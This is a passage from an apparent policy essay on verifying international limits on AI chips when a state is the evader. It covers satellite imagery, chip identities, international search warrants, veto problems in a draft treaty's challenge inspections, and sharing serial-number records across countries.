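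Some of the verification system would still work against a state evader, since inspectors could still use satellite images and the identities they read from the chips themselves. Foreign sellers' ledgers would also help if the state imports its chips, but not if it makes its own.

Access to buildings also becomes much harder when the evader is a state, because a state can have powers over an inspection that a company lacks over a police search. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests international search warrants, approved by a judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. Under MIRI's draft, a challenge inspection needs a consensus of the treaty's council. Read literally, this would let the United States or China veto an inspection of its own site. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors.

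Governments can make a later extension easier by keeping copies of the records outside any one state's control from the start. Chipmakers could give several countries a list of serial numbers when they sell chips, with confidential customer details sealed until a dispute arose. If governments waited ten years, the only full record of the chips sold in the meantime might be the suspect state's own.
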